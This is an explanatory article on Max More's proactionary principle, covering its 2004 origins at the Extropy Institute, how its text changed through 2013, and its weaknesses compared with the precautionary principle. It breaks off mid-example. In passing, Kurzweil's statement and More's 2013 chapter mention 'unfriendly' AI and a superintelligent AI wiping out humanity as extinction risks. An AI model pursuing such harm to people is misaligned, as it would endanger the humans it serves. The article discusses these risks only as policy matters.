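# Max More's Proactionary Principle: Origins, Text and Use in AI Debates

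## Where did the proactionary principle come from?

The proactionary principle is a rule for deciding when a society may restrict a new technology. It presumes that people are free to innovate, and it requires those who want a restriction to justify it by weighing costs and benefits in a structured way. The philosopher Max More drafted it in 2004, after an online conference about biotechnology, and offered it as a replacement for the precautionary principle.

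### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective measures against a possible harm before science has established cause and effect. Bourguignon's study for the European Parliament, *The precautionary principle* (2015), traces it to German air-pollution legislation of the 1970s, where it was called the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or "foresight principle". It spread to international environmental agreements in the 1980s and to the European Union's Maastricht Treaty in 1992. It still has no agreed definition, and its mildest and strictest versions differ widely.

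Governments adopted one influential version of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Under Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Principle 15 does not require bans or specify who must produce the evidence.

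A stricter version came from a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and campaigners at Wingspread, a conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. Their *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) called for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if some causal links "are not fully established scientifically". The statement does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. It also puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent, who therefore loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The participants wanted this because they thought risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left injured people to prove what had hurt them, according to *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), a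 report by the Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting.

Suppose early studies suggest that a new detergent turns ponds cloudy for a few weeks. Principle 15 would not apply because the damage is minor and temporary, but the Wingspread rule would require the manufacturer to show that the detergent is harmless.

This is roughly the difference between "weak" and "strong" precaution. More draws the line in the same place, calling a version weak if it covers only serious or irreversible harm and strong if it drops that condition. Bourguignon sorts the versions by how they treat uncertainty. On a minimal reading, uncertainty does not excuse inaction. On a median reading it justifies action, and on a maximal reading it requires regulation until someone has proved that there is no hazard. He also reports that most experts deny that the principle calls for bans or for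 a reversed burden of proof. In 2000, four years before More wrote, the European Commission's guidelines on the principle already called for precautionary measures to be proportional, take account of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and stay open to review.

More's account of Wingspread, in the first public draft of his principle, contains two slips. *The Proactionary Principle* dates the declaration to 1999, but the statement itself is dated 23 to 25 January 1998, and the Science and Environmental Health Network reported on it the day after the meeting closed. More also leaves out the word "fully" when he quotes the statement, which makes the signatories look readier to act on no evidence at all. Beside the quotation he places an unsourced "alternative formulation", under which no new technology may go ahead until science has proved it harmless. This is the strictest reading,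 and the Wingspread signatories asked for something less absolute, which included examining all the alternatives, including "no action".

### More and the Extropy Institute

More came to the subject as a transhumanist, someone who holds that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. He co-founded the Extropy Institute, which *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) describes as the first explicitly transhumanist organisation. More used "extropy" to mean the intelligence, order and vitality of a living or organisational system, and its drive to improve. From 1994 the Institute ran conferences on subjects such as robotics, nanotechnology and the biology of ageing.

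Extropian philosophy already contained most of the premises needed for a presumption in favour of innovation. *Principles of Extropy*, version 3.11 (More, 2003), set out seven ideals. Under "practical optimism", More recommended a rational, action-based optimism, which he called "proaction". Under "open society", he defended the liberty to experiment on the grounds that no group of experts can understand and control a whole economy, so many simultaneous trials will find better answers than a central plan. Under "self-direction", he argued that individuals should judge risks for themselves and resist others' attempts to impose their judgments of what is safe.

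In the same document, More also said that "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" was sensible, and he warned, when discussing social institutions, that changes to complex systems bring unintended consequences. The Wingspread participants had said much the same about ecosystems but drew the opposite conclusion.

The 2003 text still lacked a rule for cases where one person's choice puts others at risk. Its argument from self-direction works best when the person who takes a risk also bears it, as with someone trying an experimental treatment. Precaution is mostly about harm to third parties, such as the neighbours of a factory or people not yet born. Consent does not settle those cases, so a rival to the precautionary principle needed a way to weigh harms and benefits across people and a rule for who bears the burden of proof. Max More added both in 2004.

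By then the Extropy Institute had wanted to confront its opponents for some years. *Conferences & Summits*, the Institute's record of its events, describes the 2001 conference, Extro 5, as part of a strategy "to mount a cultural counter-offensive". The opponents it lists include Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted some lines of research given up, and Daniel Callahan, a bioethicist who wanted to make longevity research "socially despicable". At the same conference, the designer Natasha Vita-More introduced a "Progress Action Coalition", or Pro-Act.

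### What the summit was answering

*Beyond Therapy*, released in October 2003, prompted the next round of debate. It was a report from the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush and was chaired by the bioethicist Leon Kass. The report dealt with uses of biotechnology that go beyond healing the sick, such as improving children, enhancing performance, slowing ageing and brightening mood. The Council set out ethical worries but did not propose legislation.

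The most basic worry was about what makes a human life go well. *Caution and the Way Forward* (More, 2004) quotes Kass's view that efforts to overcome human biological limits raised questions about "the nature and meaning of human flourishing" and threatened dehumanisation. Kass also warned against pursuing perfection and asked people to appreciate the "giftedness" of the world. The report's chapter "Ageless Bodies" discussed the social difficulties that very long lives might bring. Kass had made that case before, in a 2001 essay where he asked how much more life people should want, "assuming it to be healthy and vigorous". The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey quotes the essay in a chapter of More and Vita-More's collection.

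The precautionary principle deals with harms that science has not yet established. Kass asked whether longer life would be good for people even if the medicine worked perfectly, and a rule about evidence and burdens of proof does little to settle that question. Nevertheless, in a press release of 14 February 2004, the Extropy Institute (2004) announced a "ProActionary Statement" to counter both *Beyond Therapy* and the use of the precautionary principle against biotechnology.

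The Institute issued that release before the summit opened on 15 February, and by then it had already chosen the target and very nearly the name. Yet in his drafts More presents the principle as having emerged from a critical discussion at the summit, and he repeated this in *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)*.

### The Vital Progress Summit

The Vital Progress Summit ran online from 15 to 29 February 2004, chaired by Vita-More, by then president of the Extropy Institute. Under the Institute's plan, keynote authors would write statements to focus the discussion, "catalyst" participants would debate them and add their own comments, and everyone else could then contribute. The organisers meant to combine the results into a single position. They promised a concise response to the precautionary principle, a policy and values statement against *Beyond Therapy*, and a collection of links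 to sympathetic organisations and journalists. They planned to follow these with course materials for schools and colleges.

A second press release, from the Extropy Institute (2004) on 20 February, lists thirteen keynote authors. Besides More, Vita-More and de Grey they were:

- Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*
- Robert Freitas, who wrote on medical nanotechnology
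- Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist
- Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research
- Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation
- Michael Shapiro, a law professor
- Lee Silver, a molecular biologist
- Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine and society at UCLA
- Roy Walford, a pathologist who studied ageing
- Michael West, head of the biotechnology company Advanced Cell Technology

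In his draft, More names only ten keynote participants and thanks Minsky, Silver and West as supporters, perhaps because those three never wrote statements. The Institute had advertised a "discussion and debate", but the summit is better understood as a drafting session among allies, since nobody on the list belonged to Kass's council or was known for defending the precautionary principle.

Kurzweil's *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (2004) illustrates the reasoning. He first grants the dangers. He writes that an ordinary college laboratory already has the means to create pathogens more dangerous than nuclear weapons, that unrestrained self-replicating nanoscale robots would endanger everything physical, and that "unfriendly" AI is "the most daunting challenge of all". He then argues against "relinquishment", the proposal to stop technological progress or give up whole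 fields of research, partly because further progress could relieve suffering. He also argues that relinquishment is impractical, because nanotechnology grows out of a general trend towards smaller devices, pursued in a great many projects that only a totalitarian government could stop. He adds that a ban short of that would push the work underground, leaving the expertise with the least responsible people, and would hold back the defences everyone else would need.

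He cites computer viruses as evidence, arguing that defenders have largely kept them under control because knowledge of how they work is widely available, and that attempts to restrict that knowledge would have slowed the response. Kurzweil had used the example before, at Extro 5. According to Reason's *Live from Extro 5* (2001), he added that people would defend themselves far more vigorously against a technology they thought might kill them.

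Kurzweil's argument relies heavily on an analogy to one case. A damaged computer can usually be restored from a copy, and defenders of software have had many chances to learn from their failures, but an engineered pandemic might not allow a second chance. Kurzweil partly concedes this when he calls the contest between attack and defence "quite clearly a race" and admits that any given protection works only up to a certain level of sophistication. His argument is strongest against bans on entire fields. It is much less relevant to the usual question in precaution, which is whether to hold back a particular chemical or crop until more evidence comes in. His statement never mentions the precautionary principle by name.

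Other keynote authors made different arguments in essays they published elsewhere. In *Caution and the Way Forward*, which appeared in May 2004, More treats opposition to life extension mainly as anxiety. He argues that Copernicus, Darwin and the discovery of the unconscious each unsettled humanity's picture of itself, and that the remaking of human beings is the fourth such shock. Most of this describes Kass's motives and does not refute his position. More also makes two stronger arguments. The first is that nobody can prove a technology safe without trying it, so a demand for prior proof can never be met. The second is that no one will force longer life on Kass, and he should leave others free to pursue it. More adds that neither side's choices harm the other, but that is exactly what is in dispute if a society of people who live for centuries would be a different place for everyone in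 it.

De Grey gives Kass more credit. In his chapter for More and Vita-More, he accepts that morality rests more on instinct than on logic, and that repugnance can carry wisdom. But he argues that instincts change when people notice that they conflict with deeper ones, as happened with attitudes to homosexuality. Since almost everyone finds death repugnant, he expects people to stop accepting death from old age too. He thus answers *Beyond Therapy* from its own premises, whereas the proactionary principle contains no such argument.

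Bailey's journalism shows how the two disputes were connected. In Reason's *Making the Future Safe*, he reported that the bioethicist George Annas wanted to apply the precautionary principle to technological innovation and had drafted a model treaty to ban reproductive cloning and inheritable genetic changes. So the summit's authors had not invented the link between precaution and limits on human biotechnology, even if the Council itself argued on other grounds.

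### From draft to unfinished book

More wrote up the result as version 1.0, a "draft for public comment", and the Institute asked readers to send comments to its board. The draft was circulating by mid-May 2004. Fight Aging!, a website that campaigns for longer healthy life, quoted it at length in a post titled *The Proactionary Principle*, on which the first reader comment is dated 16 May. The site recommended the principle as an answer to opponents of stem cell therapies, regenerative medicine and "extended healthy longevity".

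In that first comment, posted within days of the principle's release, Stephen Gordon, a sympathetic reader, compared More's approach to a test for negligence that the American judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case. In Hand's test, *B* is the burden of preventing a harm, *P* is its probability and *L* is the loss if it happens. Accepting the risk is reasonable if *B* is greater than *P* × *L*. Gordon then tried the formula on embryonic stem cell research, where the destruction of the embryo is certain, so *P* equals 1. The result depends on how large a loss that destruction is. As he noted, people disagree about this, so weighing costs and benefits in this case restates the dispute without resolving it.

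In the draft, More defends genetically modified crops, medical biotechnology, pesticides and the chlorination of water, and he lists "the ravages of aging" among the ills that new technology should relieve. The draft does not mention artificial intelligence, so people who later applied the principle in debates about AI were extending a text that More wrote against limits on biotechnology and chemicals.

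The Institute scheduled a second summit for winter 2005, and More kept revising. On 8 November 2005, he asked the Institute's mailing list for comments on an "almost-final version" with ten component principles instead of the original seven (More 2005, *The Proactionary Principle*). He called the principle "the center of the book I'm halfway through writing". The Institute closed in 2006, when its board judged its mission essentially complete, and More published the March 2008 version on his own blog. The book seems never to have appeared. The 2013 collection More edited with Vita-More includes a ten-page chapter on the principle, but its note on him lists several essays and no book on the subject.

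## What does the principle say, and how did its text change?

More wrote at least four versions of the proactionary principle between 2004 and 2008: version 1.0, drafted after the summit; version 1.2, dated 29 July 2005; a draft he sent to the Extropy Institute's mailing list in November 2005; and a March 2008 post on his blog. Each states the principle briefly and then divides it into numbered component principles. Later writers sometimes mix the versions. In 2016, for example, Wikipedia's article *Proactionary principle* put the summary from version 1.0 above the component names from version 1.2.

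### The ten components

Version 1.2 is the earliest of the four texts to have ten components, and the first to give each of them a name. More introduces them as "nine component principles" and then lists ten:

1. Freedom to innovate. People may develop a technology unless someone makes the case for restricting it. The burden of proof falls on whoever proposes the restriction, and decision makers should examine every such proposal closely.
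2. Objectivity. Decision makers should follow the available science and not "emotionally shaped perceptions". They should forecast by an explicit method and disclose it, choose experts with no stake in the outcome, have a devil's advocate argue the other side, and let a review panel audit the work.
3. Comprehensiveness. They should compare all reasonable options, including doing nothing. The comparison has to cover opportunity cost (the benefit lost when a society delays or abandons a technology), the risks of whatever people would use instead, and effects that come later or spread thinly over many people.
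4. Openness. They should consider the interests of everyone the decision might affect, and let those people contribute.
5. Simplicity. Their methods should be no more complex than necessary.
6. Triage. They should deal with known and proven threats to health and the environment before they act against hypothetical ones.
7. Symmetrical treatment. They should judge technological and natural risks by the same standard, and count a technology's benefits in full.
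8. Proportionality. They should consider a restriction only if the possible harm is both severe and reasonably probable. If the activity also brings benefits, they should discount the harm according to how easily people could adapt to it. The restriction should then be no bigger than the probable effects warrant.
9. Prioritization. When they choose between ways of reducing side effects, human and other intelligent life comes before other species, non-lethal threats to human health come before threats to the environment alone, and immediate threats come before distant ones. They should also prefer the measure with the highest expected value, favouring action on more certain threats and on irreversible or lasting damage.
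10. Renew and refresh. They should set a trigger for reopening the decision, far enough ahead that conditions may have changed.

The eighth component tests a harm for both severity and probability, and the harm must pass both tests. The detergent that clouds ponds for a few weeks would fail on severity even if the clouding were certain, and a catastrophe would fail on probability if the chance were small enough, however bad the outcome.

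The expected value in the ninth is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A measure with a 50% chance of preventing 100 illnesses has an expected value of 50 illnesses prevented. One with a 1% chance of preventing 20,000 has an expected value of 200, although the threat it addresses is much less certain. So a preference for more certain threats is a poor guide to expected value unless the threats are about the same size. A reader raised this kind of objection under a post at Econlib (2007), an economics website, and suggested that More add "ceteris paribus", or "other things being equal". The post described triage, symmetrical treatment and prioritization as the best components, and said that opportunity cost underlies all of More's discussion.

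### More's own case: nanotechnology

Nine days before the date on version 1.2, More gave a lecture at a workshop in Lincoln, Vermont, applying the principle to nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. In the lecture, printed the following year, More (2006) listed dangerous nanoparticles, targeted weapons and "cancerous self-replication" among the risks, and material abundance, better health, much longer lives and environmental restoration among the possible benefits. He asked how far to constrain the technology, and by what means.

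If an agency proposed to ban a new nanoparticle from consumer goods, it would have to justify the ban, and the manufacturer would not have to prove the particle safe. The agency would also have to explain how it arrived at its forecast of harm. More thought this step mattered a good deal, because he believed that people judge unfamiliar risks badly and that regulators have their own reasons to favor restriction. A regulator who approves a harmful product may end up on the front page, but hardly anyone notices when a regulator keeps a useful product off the market. More's example of a harmful approval was thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. The example is poor because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve thalidomide at the time, but the difference in incentives still exists.

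As a remedy, More proposed a better procedure in which agencies would publish their forecasting methods for others to criticise and appoint someone to prepare the case against each major decision. He thought this was remarkably effective, but said almost no company or government agency did it.

The agency would then have to ask what manufacturers would use instead of the particle, and whether the substitute might be worse. More wanted decision makers to trace such effects to the third and fourth order, though he admitted that nobody can foresee all of a technology's benefits. The agency also could not treat the particle as suspect merely because it was synthetic. More gave an example from farming. He thought people examined genetically engineered crops much more closely than traditional ones, even though some natural fertilising methods cause run-off that engineered crops can reduce.

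He did not go through the remaining components one by one, but how they would apply is fairly clear. Under openness, the agency would hear from factory workers who handle the particle as well as from its buyers. Under triage and prioritization, it would give any proven harm to those workers priority over fears about self-replicating machines, which nobody had built in 2005. It would also set a date to review the evidence again.

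On proportionality, More asked whether a restriction's benefits would justify its drawbacks. He argued that regulation would help least against military and terrorist uses, since terrorists would not submit their devices to the FDA. He also warned that global regulation might impose the most restrictive policies on everyone. He suggested alternatives such as industry standards, self-regulation, published scorecards and pressure from socially responsible investors.

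The argument about terrorists works against product licensing but is weaker against controls on equipment or materials, which do not depend on a terrorist's cooperation. More did not estimate how likely or how large any of the harms might be, so he never decided whether a particular restriction passed his test.

In the same lecture, More called the principle "neither inherently biased against innovation nor against caution". This is hard to reconcile with the first component, because a burden of proof decides cases where the evidence is inconclusive, and More decides them in favour of innovation.

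### What changed between 2004 and 2008

| | Version 1.0 (2004) | Version 1.2 (July 2005) | Draft of November 2005 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of components | 7 | 10 (introduced as 9) | 10 | 10 |
| Who has duties under the opening summary | People proposing restrictions | People developing, deploying or restricting technology | As in version 1.2 | No particular group; three short formulas replace the summary |
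| Openness, simplicity and review | Absent | Present | Present | Present |
| Triage | Separate component | Separate component | Part of prioritization | Part of prioritization |
| Differences in people's values | Absent | Absent | "Respect Tradeoffs" | "Respect Diversity in Values" |
| Intelligent life ranks above other species | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit on restrictions | Proportionate | Proportionate | Proportionate | Proportionate, and as narrow as is effective |
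| Compensation for harm | In the commentary only | In the commentary only | Absent | Absent |

The most important change in 2005 was to the opening summary. Version 1.0 set out "several imperatives when restrictive measures are proposed", so all the duties fell on people who wanted to restrict something. Version 1.2 described "a range of responsibilities" for anyone considering whether and how to "develop, deploy, or restrict" a technology, so inventors also had to assess risks. But More attached no consequence to neglecting this duty, and all four texts put the burden of proof on those proposing a restriction. An inventor who skipped the assessment could therefore still go ahead unless someone else made the case for a restriction.

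The summary's test for comparing measures also changed. In 2004 More favoured those with "a high expectation value", and in 2005 those with "the highest payoff relative to their costs". If the new phrase refers to a ratio, it can change the ranking. Suppose a small measure costs $1 million and prevents $10 million of expected damage, while a large one costs $100 million and prevents $300 million. The large measure has the higher net benefit, $200 million against $9 million, but the small one has the higher ratio, returning ten times its cost rather than three. More did not explain which comparison he meant, and he kept the older phrase in the ninth component.

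Version 1.0 had only one sentence on objectivity, about following the science and allowing for common biases in reasoning. Version 1.2 added the forecasting procedures, disinterested experts and devil's advocate, as well as openness, simplicity and review. The review component applies to any decision, so it could be used to reconsider a permission as well as a ban. More also widened the priority rules. In 2004 they covered only the choice among "measures to restrict technological innovation", but from 2005 they covered any measure to reduce side effects, which would include cleaning up pollution or helping people adapt to it.

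In the November draft, More merged triage into prioritization and added "Respect Tradeoffs", which kept the total at ten components. Under the new component, decision makers should recognise that people hold different values and, where feasible, let them make their own tradeoffs. He had complained in Vermont that the precautionary principle denied this freedom to poorer countries, which might accept some environmental damage in return for faster development. In his message to the list, he called the text with seven components "the previous version", although version 1.2 came between it and the November draft.

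In *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)*, More summed up the principle in slogans, the briefest of which was "Progress should not bow to fear, but should proceed with eyes wide open." He added that the exact wording mattered less than the ideas, but some of his revisions changed what the principle requires. He now wanted restrictions to apply "as narrowly as possible consistent with being effective". If a nanoparticle were dangerous only when inhaled, for example, an agency could ban it from sprays but would have to allow it in solid goods. He also corrected the review component, which had previously required only that a review come late enough for conditions to have changed. The review now had to come early enough for corrective action to be effective and affordable.

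More dropped the rule that put "human and other intelligent life" above other species and gave no reason. The practical difference may be small, because human health still ranked above harm to the environment alone. But that phrase had been the only place in the components where he gave any weight to intelligent beings other than humans.

### Kevin Kelly and the restitution rule

Writers often credit More with a rule that whoever causes harm must remedy it quickly, but none of these four texts includes that rule among its components. He came closest in the commentary to versions 1.0 and 1.2, where he wrote that the principle could handle mixed effects through "compensation and remediation instead of prohibition". He also approved of the common law for holding people liable for the injuries they cause. He did not say who should pay under his own principle, or how soon.

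The rule comes from Kevin Kelly, who helped to found *Wired* magazine. In The Technium's *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, an undated post on his blog, Kelly reduced More's ten components to "five of my own". He added a hyphen to the name to avoid confusion, and conceded that More might not recognise the result. These are his rules:

1. Anticipation. Use every tool of forecasting, from controlled experiments to science fiction, and imagine what would happen if everyone had the technology for free.
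2. Continuous assessment. Go on testing a technology for as long as people use it, with particular attention to groups who may be more susceptible to harm.
3. Prioritize risks, including natural ones. Kelly takes this rule largely from More and quotes his sentence on symmetrical treatment.
4. Rapid restitution of harm. Compensate people quickly and in proportion to the actual damage, and do not penalise anyone for harm that is only hypothetical.
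5. Redirection rather than prohibition. Find a better job for a harmful technology. Kelly would move the insecticide DDT from crop-spraying to protecting households against malaria.

More's principle is mainly a way to structure a decision, whereas Kelly's is a way to test technology by using it. Kelly argued that the worst problems are usually second-order effects, which appear only once a technology is common. People worried at first that cars would explode or their brakes would fail. Pollution, deaths among people outside the car and long commutes became serious only when there were many cars, and no early trial would have revealed them. He concluded that "the appropriate response to a new idea is to immediately try it out".

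More also believed in "learning by acting", but Kelly relies on it far more heavily, which is why he needs restitution. If a society discovers harms through use, some people will suffer them before anyone knows about them, and restitution compensates those people. Kelly has no rule about the burden of proof, and he has less need of one because in his scheme people start using the technology straight away, without an initial review where either side must prove its case.

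His method suits harms that show up early and that money can repair. In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) acknowledged that technologies that copy themselves, including some forms of nanotechnology, can be harder to test in the present because their effects can spread so far and so fast. He still opposed a moratorium and thought such technologies needed more trials. He renamed the fourth rule "Rapid Correction of Harm" and took software as his model, since programmers expect bugs and fix them. He kept restitution in the explanation, noting that the software industry does not pay it. He also wrote that More "began with ten guidelines", although version 1.0 had seven.

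### The 2013 version

More did adopt restitution in the end. His chapter in More and Vita-More's collection contains a later version with only five components, which he calls "Pro-Actions":

1. Judge by objective methods, and compare all the reasonable options.
2. Rank risks against one another, whether they come from nature or from technology.
3. Hear from everyone the decision may affect, and respect their differing values.
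4. Keep both restrictions and restitution in proportion to the harm.
5. Track how decisions turn out, and correct them.

Under the fourth, he wants those responsible for harm to bear its costs as far as reasonably possible. He suggests holding the producer liable, or the user if the user is at fault, and says that those responsible should "make restitution swiftly". Crediting More with the rule is therefore accurate for the 2013 text but not for the earlier ones.

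More does not mention Kelly in the chapter, but he very probably borrowed from Kelly's book, which had come out in 2010. Both writers have the same number of rules, use the same name for them and demand quick restitution. Both also describe the daily use of technology as a large-scale experiment and advise people to look for safer uses of a harmful product before they ban it.

More moved freedom to innovate from the numbered components into a preamble, together with the burden of proof. He dropped simplicity, and now argues that a wise procedure has to be more complex than the precautionary principle, which he calls "too simple". He restored the missing "fully" to his quotation from the Wingspread Statement, but dated the statement to 1988, ten years too early.

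This is also his first version to discuss artificial intelligence. More's list of possible causes of extinction includes runaway nanomachines, engineered viruses and a superintelligent AI that wipes out human beings. He thinks people should discuss such risks without obsessing over them, and argues that stopping progress to eliminate risk "is itself risky".

He also adds that the more uncertain and unstable a situation is, the weaker the justification for major policy changes. If a new restriction counts as a major change, doubt about a technology's effects becomes a reason not to restrict it. This is close to the reverse of Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, under which doubt does not justify delaying protective measures.

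## Can it replace the precautionary principle?

Max More offered his principle as a replacement for the precautionary principle, so it has to handle the cases precaution exists for, where a harm may be serious, the evidence is limited and the people at risk did not choose the risk. It accounts for the downsides of restrictions better than strong precaution does. But it handles unlikely catastrophes worse than weak precaution does, and its components can support opposite decisions.

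### More's six objections

In versions 1.0 and 1.2, More lists the same six faults in the precautionary principle. He expanded on them in August 2010, when he posted a chapter of his unfinished book on his blog in instalments, ending with *Perils, Part 6* (2010). The strength of these objections differs greatly between the principle's weak version, from Rio, and its strong version, from Wingspread.

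| More's objection | Weak version (Rio) | Strong version (Wingspread) |
|---|---|---|
| It assumes the worst case | Mostly misses. The threat must be serious or irreversible, but officials need not assume that it will happen | Partly fits. Any threat of harm is enough |
| It distracts from established risks | Partly fits. Officials get no way to rank threats | Fits. More threats qualify, with no ranking |
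| It assumes that regulation does no harm | Mostly misses. Measures must be cost-effective | Mostly fits. It has no cost test, though the signatories wanted "no action" among the options |
| It ignores benefits and favours nature over people | Partly fits | Mostly fits |
| It shifts the burden of proof | Misses. Principle 15 assigns no burden | Fits |
| It conflicts with common law, which holds people liable for injuries they cause | Partly fits. States may act before anyone is injured | Fits |

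Rio's cost-effectiveness clause only partly addresses the question of benefits. A measure is cost-effective if it reaches its goal more cheaply than the alternatives, even if the goal isn't worth the cost. An agency could find the cheapest way to ban a pesticide without counting the lost harvest. The European Commission filled that gap in its 2000 guidelines by asking regulators to consider benefits as well as costs.

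More's objection about harm from regulation is the strongest of the six, and his best example is RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in children. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 1999, after nine months on the market, because of a possible link to bowel obstruction. More cites an estimate of one extra obstruction per 32,000 vaccinated infants, and says that rotavirus killed one child in 250 in the developing world. On those figures, about 128 of 32,000 infants would die of rotavirus without a vaccine. Even a vaccine that prevented only half of those deaths would save 64 children for each extra obstruction.

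He exaggerates when he adds that blocking the vaccine "killed millions of children". By his figures, rotavirus killed about three million children in the five years without a vaccine. RotaShield would have had to reach and save two-thirds of them for the block to have killed even two million.

More's objection from common law is weaker. He complains that precaution works like a preliminary injunction without a court, but courts do grant such injunctions, so under common law they can sometimes stop an activity before it injures anyone. Liability also depends on whether the victim can trace the harm and the culprit can pay.

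More aims much of his rhetoric at versions of the precautionary principle stricter than Wingspread. The strictest is the unsourced formulation in his early drafts. In 2010 he quoted a different one, from a 1999 *Nature* article by Søren Holm and John Harris, who were critics of precaution. It requires measures to prevent "the possibility of harm" even when the harm is unlikely. This version is also a problem for More's own classification, which counts it as weak because it covers only "serious or irreversible" harm, even though it demands more than Wingspread does.

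More then asks which past inventions the precautionary principle would have stopped, and lists aeroplanes, aspirin, knives and the periodic table among them. Most of these examples test only the strictest versions of the principle, because it is about harms that science has not yet established, and the dangers of planes and knives are well known.

In the same chapter, More concedes that the most modest version of the precautionary principle, that people should not wait for certainty, is "entirely reasonable" taken by itself. He thinks it gives little guidance, because a regulator who restricts a product also acts under uncertainty. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel discusses a similar and standard charge, that the principle is either vacuous or irrational, depending on how one reads it. But the modest version does rule out uncertainty as an excuse for delay, and governments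 have used that excuse. Even *Over-precautionary tales*, a Prospect piece critical of precaution, accepts that governments often failed to act when the need was evident.

### Chlorine in Peru

In 2004 More quoted Elizabeth Whelan's claim that campaigners had used the precautionary principle to ban chlorine, "a health-enhancing chemical". He gave an example in his 2010 chapter, writing that activists in the late 1980s told water authorities in several countries that chlorinated drinking water caused cancer, and that Peruvian officials stopped chlorinating in many parts of the country. Cholera returned in 1991, and over the next five years 800,000 Peruvians fell ill and 6,000 died.

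More's own account weakens the example. He says the officials were in a budget crisis and found in the cancer claims "a handy excuse" to stop chlorinating, and that the water system was already deteriorating. He still thinks chlorination would probably have prevented the epidemic. If so, the case supports his point about neglecting established risks for speculative ones, but it is poor evidence that the precautionary principle caused the deaths, because the officials wanted to save money and the epidemic began before governments adopted the Rio text.

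More's other early example, the apple chemical Alar, has a similar flaw. He says it left the market in 1989 after a "misinformed public clamor", but he names no regulator who applied the precautionary principle.

### Who should have to prove what?

More says that precaution "illegitimately" shifts the burden of proof to the innovator and gives "the trump card to the status quo". But the first component of his own principle also assigns the burden before anyone has looked at the evidence, in the innovator's favor.

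Any procedure needs a rule for inconclusive evidence, so this is not a contradiction. But it does mean that the word "illegitimate" adds nothing to the argument, which is about whether allowing a harmful technology is worse than blocking a useful one. More's complaint about the amount of evidence each side must provide is stronger. He thinks activists need only raise a question, while manufacturers must answer it. A regulator could fix that by asking activists for some evidence first, without moving the burden of proof.

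The best defence of More's choice is his point in the Vermont lecture that hardly anyone notices a lost benefit. In 2010 he supported it by quoting Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the FDA, who could find no case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug. If regulators lean towards refusal, a presumption in favour of innovation might correct for this. Econlib adds the historical argument that past tolerance of drastic change led to today's living standards.

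The record of innovation is weaker support than it looks, because a list of inventions that people kept leaves out the ones they regret. More himself says that American precaution has sometimes been quite sensible. He notes that the United States banned chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, from aerosols in 1977, several years before most of Europe.

Regulators might also remain biased after a change of principle. Hal Finney, a sympathetic member of the Extropy Institute's mailing list, argued in reply to More's November 2005 draft that regulators' incentives would lead them to overestimate risks even under a neutral policy. He gave the toy example of regulators who profited from the benefits of technologies they allowed and paid for the harms. He thought incentives like these would achieve much of what More wanted "even without explicit policy change". He also warned that forecasting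 from scenarios, which some of More's advice amounts to, is prone to bias.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The best objection to More's burden of proof concerns irreversible harm, especially to people who get none of the benefit. An agency that wrongly delays a product can approve it later, but it may be unable to recall an organism that has spread.

Suppose releasing a modified insect now would bring $5 million in benefits over the next year, with a 10% chance of $100 million in permanent damage. A year's study would show whether the damage will happen. The expected loss from releasing now is $10 million, so waiting is better. If the developer could remove the insect and undo all the damage for $20 million, the expected loss would be only $2 million, and releasing it now would be better.

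More replies that people can reverse most environmental changes at a price, and that an irreversible change may still be trivial. Both points are fair. The harm from delay can also be irreversible, as it was for the children who died of rotavirus. The example also assumes that a study can settle the question, whereas More thinks people learn mostly by acting. But none of these points is a reason to put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions when the damage would be both large and permanent.

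The philosophers Holbrook and Briggle, in *Knowledge kills action*, illustrate the problem of third parties with fracking, in which companies pump fluid underground at high pressure to release oil and gas. The companies collect the gains but do not bear the full burden of contamination. Under More's rule, residents who wanted a restriction would have to make the case for it, although the company is likely to know more about its own chemicals. The restitution More added in 2013 would help the residents if they could trace the damage and the company could still pay.

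In 2006 the futurist Jamais Cascio proposed a rule that addresses irreversibility directly. The blog post *Cascio's Reversibility Principle* (2006) quotes it in full. When a beneficial technology might have significant bad results, Cascio wants decisions made with "a strong bias towards the ability to step back and reverse". Under this rule, for example, developers should design genetically modified organisms so that they can be removed from the environment if problems emerge. Cascio keeps several of More's requirements, including scientific grounding, an estimate of lost benefits and later review. He adds that decision makers should consider how people might misuse a technology and how it might interact with existing systems.

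Under Cascio's rule, innovators can earn permission by making a mistake easier to undo, even when nobody can say how likely the mistake is. He admits that reversal may be impossible and outcomes hard to predict, and he offers the rule as a heuristic. The blogger doubts that anyone would reverse course in practice, because companies protect what is profitable, banned technologies move to black markets and armies do not give up weapons. Those doubts also apply to More's promise of later review.

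### When the components disagree

Suppose a health agency can afford only one of two programmes, which cost the same. A malaria programme is certain to prevent 1,000 deaths. A laboratory-safety programme would remove a 1% chance of an outbreak that kills a million people, which is 10,000 expected deaths. Under triage, the agency should choose the malaria programme, because malaria is a known and proven threat. But the laboratory-safety programme would prevent ten times as many expected deaths, and it would still prevent more than the malaria programme if the chance of an outbreak were anything above one in 1,000.

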